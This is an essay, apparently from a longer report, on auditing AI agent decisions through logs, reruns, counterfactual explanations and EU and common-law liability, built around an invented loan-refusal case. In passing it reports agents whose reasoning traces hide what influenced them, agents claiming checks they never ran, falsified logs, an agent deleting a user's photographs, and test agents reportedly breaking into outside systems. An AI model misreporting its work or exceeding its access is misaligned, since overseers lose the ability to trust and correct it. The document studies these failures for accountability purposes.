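The usual reply, that a lawyer can cross-examine the officer, who may lose a job or face prosecution for lying, is only partly convincing. The threat of punishment discourages lies, but the shoppers were not lying, and they answered a direct question with a sincere denial. Cross-examination works best when the questioner can compare the answer with other evidence, such as a payslip that the officer overlooked. A questioner can compare an agent's account with its log in the same way.

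An agent is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because it can consider the same file afresh many times and a loan officer cannot. The lender can submit the same application 500 times under one name and 500 times under another, then compare the number of refusals. That would show whether the name affects the agent's decisions as it runs now, even if no trace mentions it.

But the officer can remember June, and can volunteer a fact that nobody thought to ask about. The officer may also decide more carefully knowing that they will have to answer for the decision, whereas no penalty matters to the agent. The lender can bear the consequences instead, but this improves the explanation only if someone at the lender has to check it before it goes out. A model's blind spot could also affect every lender that uses it, while an officer's affects only that officer's files. The psychology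 is therefore a better reason to check loan officers' explanations than to leave agents' explanations unchecked.

### How much a trace is worth as evidence

The lender should use the trace to decide where to look. To explain the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data, the lender needs confirmation from outside the trace, which is easy to get in her case. The trace contains the date 31 March and the word "unemployed", which saved the lender an hour of searching the log. The log contains the sub-agent's reply, the entry in her file and the income of zero that went to the scoring model, and the lender can write its letter from those records.

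Nobody can confirm in the same way why the model took the reply to mean that she had no job, but the lender probably doesn't owe her that part of the explanation.

A lender can also test how reliable its own agent's traces are. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests checking whether agents that report ruling something out actually ran the relevant checks. If the loan agent reports in its traces that it looked for a current employer in 200 cases, but the logs contain such a search in only 120 of them, the lender knows to verify that claim every time.

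Cases are harder when the suspected reason, such as an applicant's foreign-sounding name, would leave no mark in the log. A trace that mentions the name is a serious warning, but a trace that doesn't is much weaker evidence that the name played no part. Suppose names influence 30 of the lender's 300 daily refusals, and traces mention a name only when it influenced the decision. If the agent discloses the influence 70% of the time, 279 traces will not mention a name, and names will still have influenced 9 of those refusals, or about 3%. At the 25% disclosure rate that Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share would be about 8%, hardly better than the 10% the lender would have assumed without reading any traces. A lender that tells a regulator its agent ignores names should therefore have run the same applications under different names and be able to produce the results.

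## What must a deployer record, and how does a record become an explanation?

The lender can trace the refusal only because its log happens to contain every link between the sub-agent's reply and the low score, which many logs would not. If the log showed only the score, the lender could tell the applicant that the score was too low, but it could not record in July what the agent had read in June.

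### What the record has to contain

Each item in the table answers a question someone is likely to ask later. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Item | Later question | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Which agent did this? | Loan agent 4.2 and the employment sub-agent, each with its own identifier |
| Principal | For whom did it act? | The lender |
| Authority | Was it allowed to? | It may read six months of transactions and decide on loans up to €5,000 |
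| Versions | Which system decided? | The language model, prompts, scoring model and lending rules in use on 12 June |
| Inputs | What information did it have? | The form, credit file and transactions as they stood that day |
| Tool calls and results | What did it ask, and what came back? | The question to the sub-agent and the exact reply |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and to what? | Nobody |
| Outcome | What did it change? | It entered a refusal and sent an email |

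An agent needs its own identifier, separate from any employee's login. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's mail gateway records four emails with attachments from its agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. Because people could also use the account, nobody can establish who sent the fourth.

The firm in that case also claims that "a person approves every external email". One email went to a press address after a user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy required a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server that issues permissions had none on file. Only the agent had recorded the click. Zhao therefore wants records that tie each approval to the exact action and come from a system the agent does not control.

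If an employee reviewed the lender's refusals, an entry such as "approved, 10:42" would not show whether the employee had reviewed the case carefully or clicked without thinking. The lender should record which refusal the employee approved and what evidence was on the screen, though even that record could not prove what the employee understood.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists twelve requirements for a record that would let someone work out later which step caused an outcome. One is to save outside data as the agent found it, along with the time, because a link to a credit file is little use once the file has changed. Another is to note which earlier outputs each step used. This adds almost no overhead, and in the loan example it would show that no step after step 4 used the bank transactions. The list is one researcher's draft, and nobody has tried it on a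 working system.

### What the standards ask for

The AI Act sets no minimum contents for a loan agent's log, so a lender might look to the technical standards that will support the Act. According to Mahale, the European Commission's request for those standards has a 32-word specification for logging, which requires the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12, the article that leaves the log's contents open.

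In September 2026 the European logging standard was awaiting approval, and a related international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, covers an earlier draft of the international standard. The information to log is mostly error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps and identifiers. But no operation failed in the loan example. The agent asked a question, got a true reply and carried on, so a lender could log every error and still have no record of the mistake. The draft does not prescribe a fixed format, so a lender can record more.

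Work on agent identity has produced a more specific list. A July 2026 draft from the IETF (2026), the body behind many internet standards, requires audit records to include at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource it accesses
- the action it requests, and whether the system allows it
- the time, and an identifier that links related events
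- any assessment of risk that influenced that decision
- any later withdrawal or correction of access, and why.

This is a security log. It would show that the loan agent had permission to query the bank transactions and did so at 10:14, but not what the agent found. Zhao points out that the minimum does not include the details of an action, such as an email's recipient. The draft is Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which is still work in progress.

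The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the agency received more than 600 formal responses.

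Until these projects finish, software defaults will probably have more influence on what companies record. Many companies monitor their software using conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the number of tokens (pieces of words) that a model reads as "recommended" information and the text itself as "opt-in". A lender that never opted in might learn in July that its model had read 6,200 tokens at step 6, but not that they included the date 31 March.

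### Could someone have changed the record?

The lender writes the log and may later have to defend itself with it, so the applicant or a regulator may suspect that someone has edited it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of each row also depends on the row before it:

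hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

Suppose row 6 contains "unemployed" and somebody later changes it to "poor credit history". The stored hash h₆ no longer matches the row. If the editor recalculates it, row 7 no longer matches, because h₇ was calculated from the old h₆. An editor with full access could recalculate every row to the end and produce a valid new chain. The lender can guard against this by regularly sending its latest hash to someone else, who can then see if that hash is later changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that people still have to trust the operator of any log that an operator keeps for itself.

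A hash chain also cannot show that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and made the software falsify the log while it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. All 28 chains passed verification.

Records can be incomplete even when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, it lost replies in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, though the saved logs looked orderly.

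Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to three language models. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of human readers caught 37% of the altered records. Comparing each record with a second log kept outside the agent's software worked far better. In a separate test, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

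So a second, independent record seems worth more than a stronger seal on the first. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and each outside service each record their own part, with a shared identifier connecting the records. The lender already has some of these records, because the credit agency logs when the lender requested the file and the mail server logs when the refusal went out. But no outsider saw the entry at step 6. The lender could cover that step by routing all messages between the agent and its language model through a separate gateway that keeps copies.

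Proving a claim about every case takes more evidence than disproving it. If the lender claimed that an employee reviews every refusal, one unreviewed refusal would disprove it. To prove the claim, the lender would need a complete list of refusals from a source where the agent could not have omitted any.

### What gets in the way

**Hidden reasoning.** The lender cannot log a full reasoning trace if the model's developer supplies only a summary. This is a smaller loss than not having the software company's secret prompt, because the evidence the lender needs lies outside the trace. The company could give the lender a hash of the prompt in June. If a court later ordered the company to disclose the prompt, the lender could use the hash to check that it was the same one.

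The lender should ask for more than a contractual promise from its supplier to keep good logs. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the UK regulator ICO expects organisations to have evidence about their suppliers' data sources and controls, not just contractual assurances. The lender could reasonably apply the same standard and ask for one complete sample log before it signs.

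Developers withdraw old models, and a rerun on the successor is evidence about the successor rather than the model that made the decision. Even the same version may give different answers to the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times, with randomness set to zero, and got 80 different answers. All 80 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed after that because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the arithmetic. A lender therefore needs many reruns, and enough notice of a model's retirement to finish them for any open dispute.

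**Data protection.** The full log of one loan application contains six months of the applicant's purchases, perhaps including pharmacy bills and trade union dues. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, addresses such problems in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, keeping data "just in case" can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations may keep only what they need. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* lists the regulator's remedies, including limiting logs, replacing names with codes and setting retention periods.

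In the loan example, a deployer that compromised by keeping only the data the agent used would lose the record of the salary payments that prove the agent wrong, because the agent did not use them.

A better approach is to keep everything for a limited time, allow few people to see it, and then delete the content. *aiAuthZ* describes how to do this without breaking the hash chain. The chain covers a hash of each item instead of the item itself, so the operator can erase the item and the chain still verifies. But the hash can reveal an erased item if it was a single word, since anyone could hash "employed" and "unemployed" and see which one matches.

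How long to keep the content is harder to decide. The AI Act will require lenders to keep logs for at least six months, and providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. Mahale would keep the logs for ten years too, but does not analyse whether the GDPR would allow it. Ten years would be difficult to justify for the bank transactions of everyone who asked for a small loan.

**Cost.** Most items in the table are short labels, and the longer texts are still cheap to store. The expensive item on Mahale's list is the probability the model gave to every possible next token, with perhaps 100,000 candidates each time. Without these probabilities, a step's effect can still be estimated, but less precisely. Reruns can also become expensive. At 5 cents each, the 80 reruns in the next part of the example would cost €4, but doing the same for all 300 daily refusals would cost €1,200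 a day. A lender would sensibly keep full records of every case and rerun only the disputed ones.

### Rerunning the loan decision

In this invented test, the applicant complains in July. An employee searches the log for the income figure and traces it back from the scoring model at step 9, through the zero at step 7, to the entry "unemployed" at step 6. The sub-agent's reply mentions only a job that ended on 31 March, but the transactions from step 4 show €2,100 from a new employer at the end of both April and May.

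The employee now has a likely cause and asks the software company to test it. The company restores the agent to the point just after step 6, with the June data and the same version of the language model. It replaces the tools at steps 11 and 12 with harmless copies, because the real ones could send the applicant 80 more emails. Canale and Soulis add a useful check to this kind of test by repeating the recorded actions before changing anything and confirming that every result is exactly the same as before.

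The agent then completes steps 7 to 12 forty times with the original entry and forty times with a corrected one.

| Entry at step 6 | Reruns | Refusals | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unemployed" | 40 | 37 (92.5%) | about 80% to 97% |
| "Employed since 1 April" | 40 | 4 (10%) | about 4% to 23% |

The intervals show how far the true rates could plausibly be from these results by chance alone. They come from Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples and which *Causal Agent Replay* also uses. The correction lowers the refusal rate by 82.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 65 to 90, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

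The lender needs the first forty reruns even though it already knows that the agent refused her. In three of them, the agent used the salary at step 7 and approved the loan despite the false entry. Without that comparison, the lender would attribute approvals to the correction that sometimes happen without it.

It also matters that both sets of reruns start at the same point. If the company had restarted from the plan at step 2 instead, the agent would have made a fresh decision at step 6 and sometimes got it right, so refusals would have fallen even if the plan was harmless. Mahale demonstrates this with a simulated four-step chain. When the steps after the chosen one are free to change, a step with no influence has the same measured effect, −0.50, as the step that mattered.

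The test shows that the false entry made a refusal very likely, given everything else in her file. It does not show why the model wrote the entry, because the test begins after the entry was written. The company would have to rerun step 6 to find out how often the agent misreads such replies. It could also delete the sub-agent's reply and rerun from there to see whether the agent would have made the entry without it, much as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does with single documents in an agent's search results.

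The test also does not prove that the entry was the only cause. A zero income may lead to a refusal only for people with a short credit history. When a failure requires two faults together, correcting either one prevents it, so separate tests would give each fault the full blame. *Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by testing steps in combination and dividing the effect between them with Shapley values. In a simulation where two steps were equally to blame, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45. The lender does not need this breakdown for its letter to the applicant, but it might in a dispute with the software company over who should pay.

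The lender also cannot be sure that the June application would have succeeded with a correct entry, because the agent still refused it in four of the forty test runs. Those refusals revealed a second fault, in which the agent added up the two payments from the new employer and divided the total by six months, turning a salary of €2,100 into €700.

### Which counterfactual should she get?

The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the GDPR. The idea owes much to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They proposed that organisations tell people which changes would have led to a different result. People could then understand the decision, find grounds to contest it or learn what to change next time, and the organisation would not have to disclose its model.

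To find a counterfactual, their method looks for a set of facts x′ that comes close to the desired result y′ while differing as little as possible from the person's real facts x. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, d measures how far the facts have moved, and λ is a weight that the software raises until the result is close enough to y′. To compare changes in euros with changes in years, d divides each change by how much people typically differ on that fact.

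Suppose the scoring model would approve the applicant if her income were €1,500 instead of zero, or if she still had no income but asked for €500 instead of €4,000. If incomes typically differ from the median by €600, the income change counts as 1,500 / 600 = 2.5. If loan amounts typically differ from their median by €1,000, the loan change counts as 3,500 / 1,000 = 3.5. The explanation would use the income change because its score is lower. If the lender's customers had more similar incomes, typically differing from the median by €400, the income change would count as 3.75, and the explanation would use the smaller loan instead.

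The known weakness of counterfactual explanations is that many are true at once, so someone has to choose among them, even if only by choosing how to measure distance from the actual case. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing its mistake could truthfully say only that a smaller loan would have been approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which helps here only if one of them reveals the mistake.

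The method also assumes that the facts about the person are correct. The applicant already earned more than €1,500, so "if you had earned €1,500" would only confuse her, while "if we had recorded an income of €1,500" points her to the income on record. The lender can confirm this second counterfactual by running the scoring model once with the new figure and applying its rules. For agents, the most useful counterfactual will often change something the agent wrote down.

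### The letter to the applicant

The lender could write:

> We refused your application for a €4,000 loan on 12 June. An automated system made this decision. It compared your income with the repayments, using your application form, your credit file, six months of bank transactions and a check on your employment. The main reason for the refusal was that the check showed your job had ended on 31 March, so the system recorded you as unemployed with no income. If it had recorded an income of at least €1,500 a month, with everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan. Your bank transactions show a salary from a new employer, so we believe our record was wrong. An employee will now reassess your application. You can send us more information, contest the decision or ask for a copy of your data.

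This explanation should pass the EU test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because it shows in plain words which data the lender used and how they led to the refusal. If an outside company had run the employment check, the lender should also name that company, because the GDPR entitles the applicant to any available information about the source of her data.

In Denver, the letter would pass the main American test, since "unemployed with no income" is specific and the lender did rely on it. But it would fall short as an adverse-action notice. If her time at her current address was another principal reason for the low score, the lender would have to list that too. The notice must also include a standard statement about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender and, if her credit file contributed to the refusal, the credit-report disclosures. It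 would also be late if the lender wrote it only after her complaint, more than 30 days after she applied.

### The file for the regulator

A data protection authority needs enough to check the letter without taking the lender's word for it. The lender's file would contain:

- the complete log of the twelve steps, with its hash chain and the copies from the gateway
- the versions of the model, prompts, scoring model and rules in use on 12 June
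- the sub-agent's exact reply next to the April and May salary payments
- all 80 reruns with their settings, including the seven that went against the general pattern
- a list of who holds which records, since the software company may have some of them
- the questions the lender cannot answer, such as why the model treated the reply as proof of unemployment, and which missing record might have answered them.

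The authority would also want to know whether other applicants had been affected. The lender can search its logs for refusals in which the employment check reported that a job had ended but the transactions showed a later salary. Suppose it finds 23 more such refusals. The applicant has no right to see the other applicants' files, but the authority can inspect them and see that the problem was not isolated.

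### Correcting the agent

The software company changes the question to the sub-agent from "Has the applicant's job ended?" to "Does she have any current employer?" It also corrects how the agent averages a new salary. The lender adds a rule at step 10 that sends an application to an employee if the recorded income is zero but a salary arrived in the previous 40 days. The software company then runs the new version several times on each of the 24 files. It also runs it on a sample of people who really are unemployed, to check that the agent has not started to invent jobs for them.

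The lender corrects the applicant's customer file but does not change the June log entry. Overwriting that entry would break the hash chain and remove the evidence for the letter, so the lender adds a new entry stating that "unemployed" was wrong and recording when it discovered the error.

The lender then reopens the other 23 applications. If it deletes its logs after six months, a search in July will only find records going back to January. It could still invite the people it refused before January to apply again, if it has kept their addresses.

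## What happens in court when nobody can explain what the agent did?

The lender could explain its refusal because it had kept a good log. Suppose it had kept almost no records and the applicant sued it for negligence. She would have to prove that the lender was careless and that this caused the refusal. Any prompts, test results and logs that might prove this belong to the lender and the software company. If neither side could establish what the agent did in June, she would lose, because the claimant has the burden of proof in an ordinary civil claim.

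A company can benefit in court when nobody can explain what its agent did. A lender that cannot say which data its agent used is probably in breach of the GDPR, but it may win a negligence case for the same reason. The law can correct this by letting courts order defendants to hand over evidence, and by presuming facts against defendants unless they prove otherwise. A new EU directive does both, but only for some kinds of harm.

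### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Under both laws, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every care. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

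The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An older agent stays under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new one.

The definition of "product" now includes software, a point lawyers had long disputed. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that software counts even if it runs as a cloud service, as most agents do. The only exception is free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

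A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what other products they will connect it to, and the effect of any ability to keep learning. An agent that behaved well on the day of sale may therefore still be defective.

Only human beings can claim, and only for three kinds of damage:

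- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

Under the directive, people can recover financial losses that follow from the damage it covers, such as the cost of restoring deleted files, but not purely financial losses. If an agent pays the same bill twice, its user cannot recover the money under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses themselves.

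### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

A deployer that buys an agent and uses it as supplied is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky's example is a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser is still liable for mistakes in the letters, but under the ordinary rules on contract and negligence. A deployer does become a manufacturer if it:

- develops an agent for its own use
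- has another company design or make one
- puts its name or trademark on an agent and so presents itself as the maker
- substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service.

The second of these could apply to many companies that think of themselves as customers. If the lender commissioned its loan agent from the software company, the lender "has a product designed", even though it wrote no code.

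A change is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. Rewriting an agent's greeting would not qualify, but giving a read-only agent the power to delete files might. If the provider offers that power as a setting, however, the provider has probably consented to the change, which then stays within the provider's control.

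The company behind the language model can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them, and no contract between the companies can reduce what the victim recovers. The victim therefore does not have to establish which company's part of the product failed, and the companies can dispute that among themselves afterwards. This matters because failure attribution is poor at identifying the part that failed.

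### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present its evidence in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), this may mean compiling and classifying material, which matters when the raw log of one task runs to hundreds of pages.

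Article 10 then lets the court presume what the claimant cannot prove. It must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. A court would probably also presume causation where it had only presumed the defect, though the wording leaves some doubt.

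Article 10(4) is the provision that most closely fits the case of an agent that nobody can explain. It applies where the defendant has disclosed its evidence and the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical complexity. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. Under the recitals, a claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make the case hard to prove.

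How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so accepting a likely defect is a real change for them, whereas English courts already accept a fact that is more likely than not. The law-firm survey *PLD implementation tracker* calls the new rules on disclosure and proof "particularly challenging" for German law. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption even easier to obtain, and doubts whether the directive allows it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the European Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions.

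Article 9 requires defendants to disclose only the evidence at their disposal, so a manufacturer that kept no log has arguably not breached it. If the AI Act required the product to have logging, the lack of it can support a presumption of defect, an example the recitals give. Most agents are not high-risk, however, so this requirement does not apply to them. If the deployer holds the log and the claimant is suing the manufacturer, Article 9 does not oblige the deployer to produce it.

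Claimants also face two deadlines, and the logs may be gone long before either. They have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and they generally lose the right to sue ten years after the product's release.

### The defences

A defendant can rebut any presumption. It can also escape liability by proving a defence, such as that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is weak for agents because it fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. For example, a supplier that replaces an agent's language model after sale cannot rely on how well the agent worked before the change.

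The development-risk defence is more promising. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. Being unable to explain the defect is not enough. Researchers have published many examples of agents misreading a correct result or acting on a false assumption, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such faults could not have been discovered. Finland will not allow the defence.

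A model developer can also argue that the fault lies in the design of the product built around its model. In the loan example, the developer would point to the narrow question put to the sub-agent.

### The deleted photographs

In this invented case, a photo-storage company offers its customers a tidying agent under its own name, but a small software firm built it. In February 2027, a customer in Germany asks the agent to remove duplicates. It deletes 9,000 family photographs and the accounts she keeps for her bookkeeping clients. The company replies that it does not know why the agent deleted them.

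She can sue the storage company as the manufacturer because its name is on the agent. Losing the photographs counts as damage, but losing the accounts does not, because she used them for work. If she paid a recovery service €600, she can claim the part spent on the photographs. Whether she gets anything for permanently lost photographs depends on German law, because the directive leaves non-financial losses to each country. If she had a free backup, she would have little to claim.

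Her instruction and the empty folders should make the claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its log. What happens next depends on the log:

| What the company produces | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A log in which the agent labels edited copies as duplicates | She can prove the defect directly |
| Nothing, although it has a log | The court presumes a defect |
| A full log that no expert can explain | The court may find an obvious malfunction, or use Article 10(4) |
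| Nothing, because it never kept a log | She has to argue obvious malfunction or a likely defect from the accident itself |

She should win in most of these, because an agent that deletes 9,000 distinct pictures when asked to remove duplicates has plainly malfunctioned. The company's best defence would be evidence that she saw a list of the files and confirmed it, which could reduce her damages or defeat the claim. If the agent was defective in obeying a false instruction from a hacker, the hacker's involvement would not help the company, because the directive does not let a third party's contribution reduce what the victim receives.

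If the storage company had run the software firm's agent in the background, without branding, commissioning or altering it, she could have used the directive only against the software firm. Her claim against the storage company would have been based on her contract with it.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

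Germany has since finished implementing the directive. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, but that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, but the rest of the UK does not.

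The delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If the photographs had belonged to a customer in Madrid and Spain still had no new law, she would have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive, but only as far as the old law's wording permits.

### The refused loan

The directive does not help the loan applicant. If she borrowed elsewhere and paid €300 more in interest, her loss would be purely financial. She might argue that the agent corrupted her data when it recorded her as unemployed, but the entry was in the lender's business records, and her loss came from the refusal.

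Her best claim for money is probably under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss. The lender must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and must be able to show that it did. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), the Court of Justice held that courts must presume the controller is at fault unless the controller proves otherwise. She still has to prove her loss and its cause. The reruns would help, because the agent usually approved her once the entry was correct. Without a log, nobody could do the reruns, and she would need other evidence that the lender would have approved her, such as its published lending criteria.

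If she sued for negligence instead, the claim would depend on national law. This is where a second EU directive was meant to help.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant disobeyed, courts would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

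The proposal would also have made causation easier to establish. Suppose the software company had instructed the lender to have an employee check every application with a recorded income of zero, and the lender had not done so. The applicant could prove that failure, but perhaps not that it led to the refusal. If it was reasonably likely that the failure had influenced the agent's output, the court would have presumed the link. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have done so only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

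She would still have had to show that the refusal cost her money and that national law compensates such a loss. The second requirement may be her larger problem, because the proposal would have made facts easier to prove without changing which losses the law compensates.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU regulation in Paris, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject it as premature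 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*).

### Should it come back?

The idea returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly got into outside organisations' systems. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which Socialist and Green members criticised the withdrawal. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove when a system decides autonomously. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.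 *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, told members that the Commission had supported the proposal but that national governments were very reluctant. He thought the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive covered some of the same issues. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had earlier objected that the proposal would have produced different rules in each country (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)).

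Kokalari does not rebut Benifei's argument, because the AI Act does not provide compensation for victims. Virkkunen's argument is better, since the proposal would have left 27 different negligence laws in place. But those differences remain without the proposal too, so this is more an argument for a stronger law than for having none.

The phone charger is not the best example for van Sparrentak's case, because the new directive already covers harm of that kind. The directive does have other gaps. It protects only human beings, so a company whose systems an agent breaks into cannot use it. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may well be true of a model under test. And nobody can claim for a purely financial loss. A new law confined to these gaps would be easier to justify than reviving the whole proposal, though nothing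 suggests that governments have become less reluctant.

### What common-law courts can do

Courts in England and the United States have older tools for dealing with missing evidence, the first of which is disclosure. An English litigant must usually hand over documents that harm its own case, and American lawyers can also question a company's engineers under oath before trial. Disclosure can be more searching than Article 9, but it costs far too much for a dispute over €300.

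The second is the adverse inference, in which a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a jeweller kept the stone from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had brought in for valuation. The judge told the jury to assume the stone was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it.

Modern American rules are more forgiving about electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the duty to preserve them starts when a party should expect a lawsuit. If the party then carelessly loses them, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A lender that routinely deleted its logs before anyone complained would face no penalty under this rule.

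English law may be stricter where a company should have made a record and did not. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a crew member had lost some of his hearing, and the shipping company had never measured the noise on board, though it had a duty to. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty deprives the claimant of evidence risks having the facts found against it. This rule could apply where an agent's actions were never logged, which Article 9 does not clearly cover, but only if the deployer had a duty to keep a log.

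Finally, a court can infer negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say why it fell, but he did not have to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. The defendant must also have controlled the thing that caused the damage.

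It is hard to infer negligence from an agent's mistake, because agents make mistakes even when their deployers are careful. Suppose careless deployers run 1,000 of every 10,000 file-tidying jobs, and their agents wrongly delete files in 5 of them. Careful deployers run the other 9,000, and their agents wrongly delete files in 9. Carelessness makes the accident five times as likely, but careless deployers account for only 5 of the 14 accidents, or 36%. A court that knew nothing else could not infer that the deployer was probably negligent.

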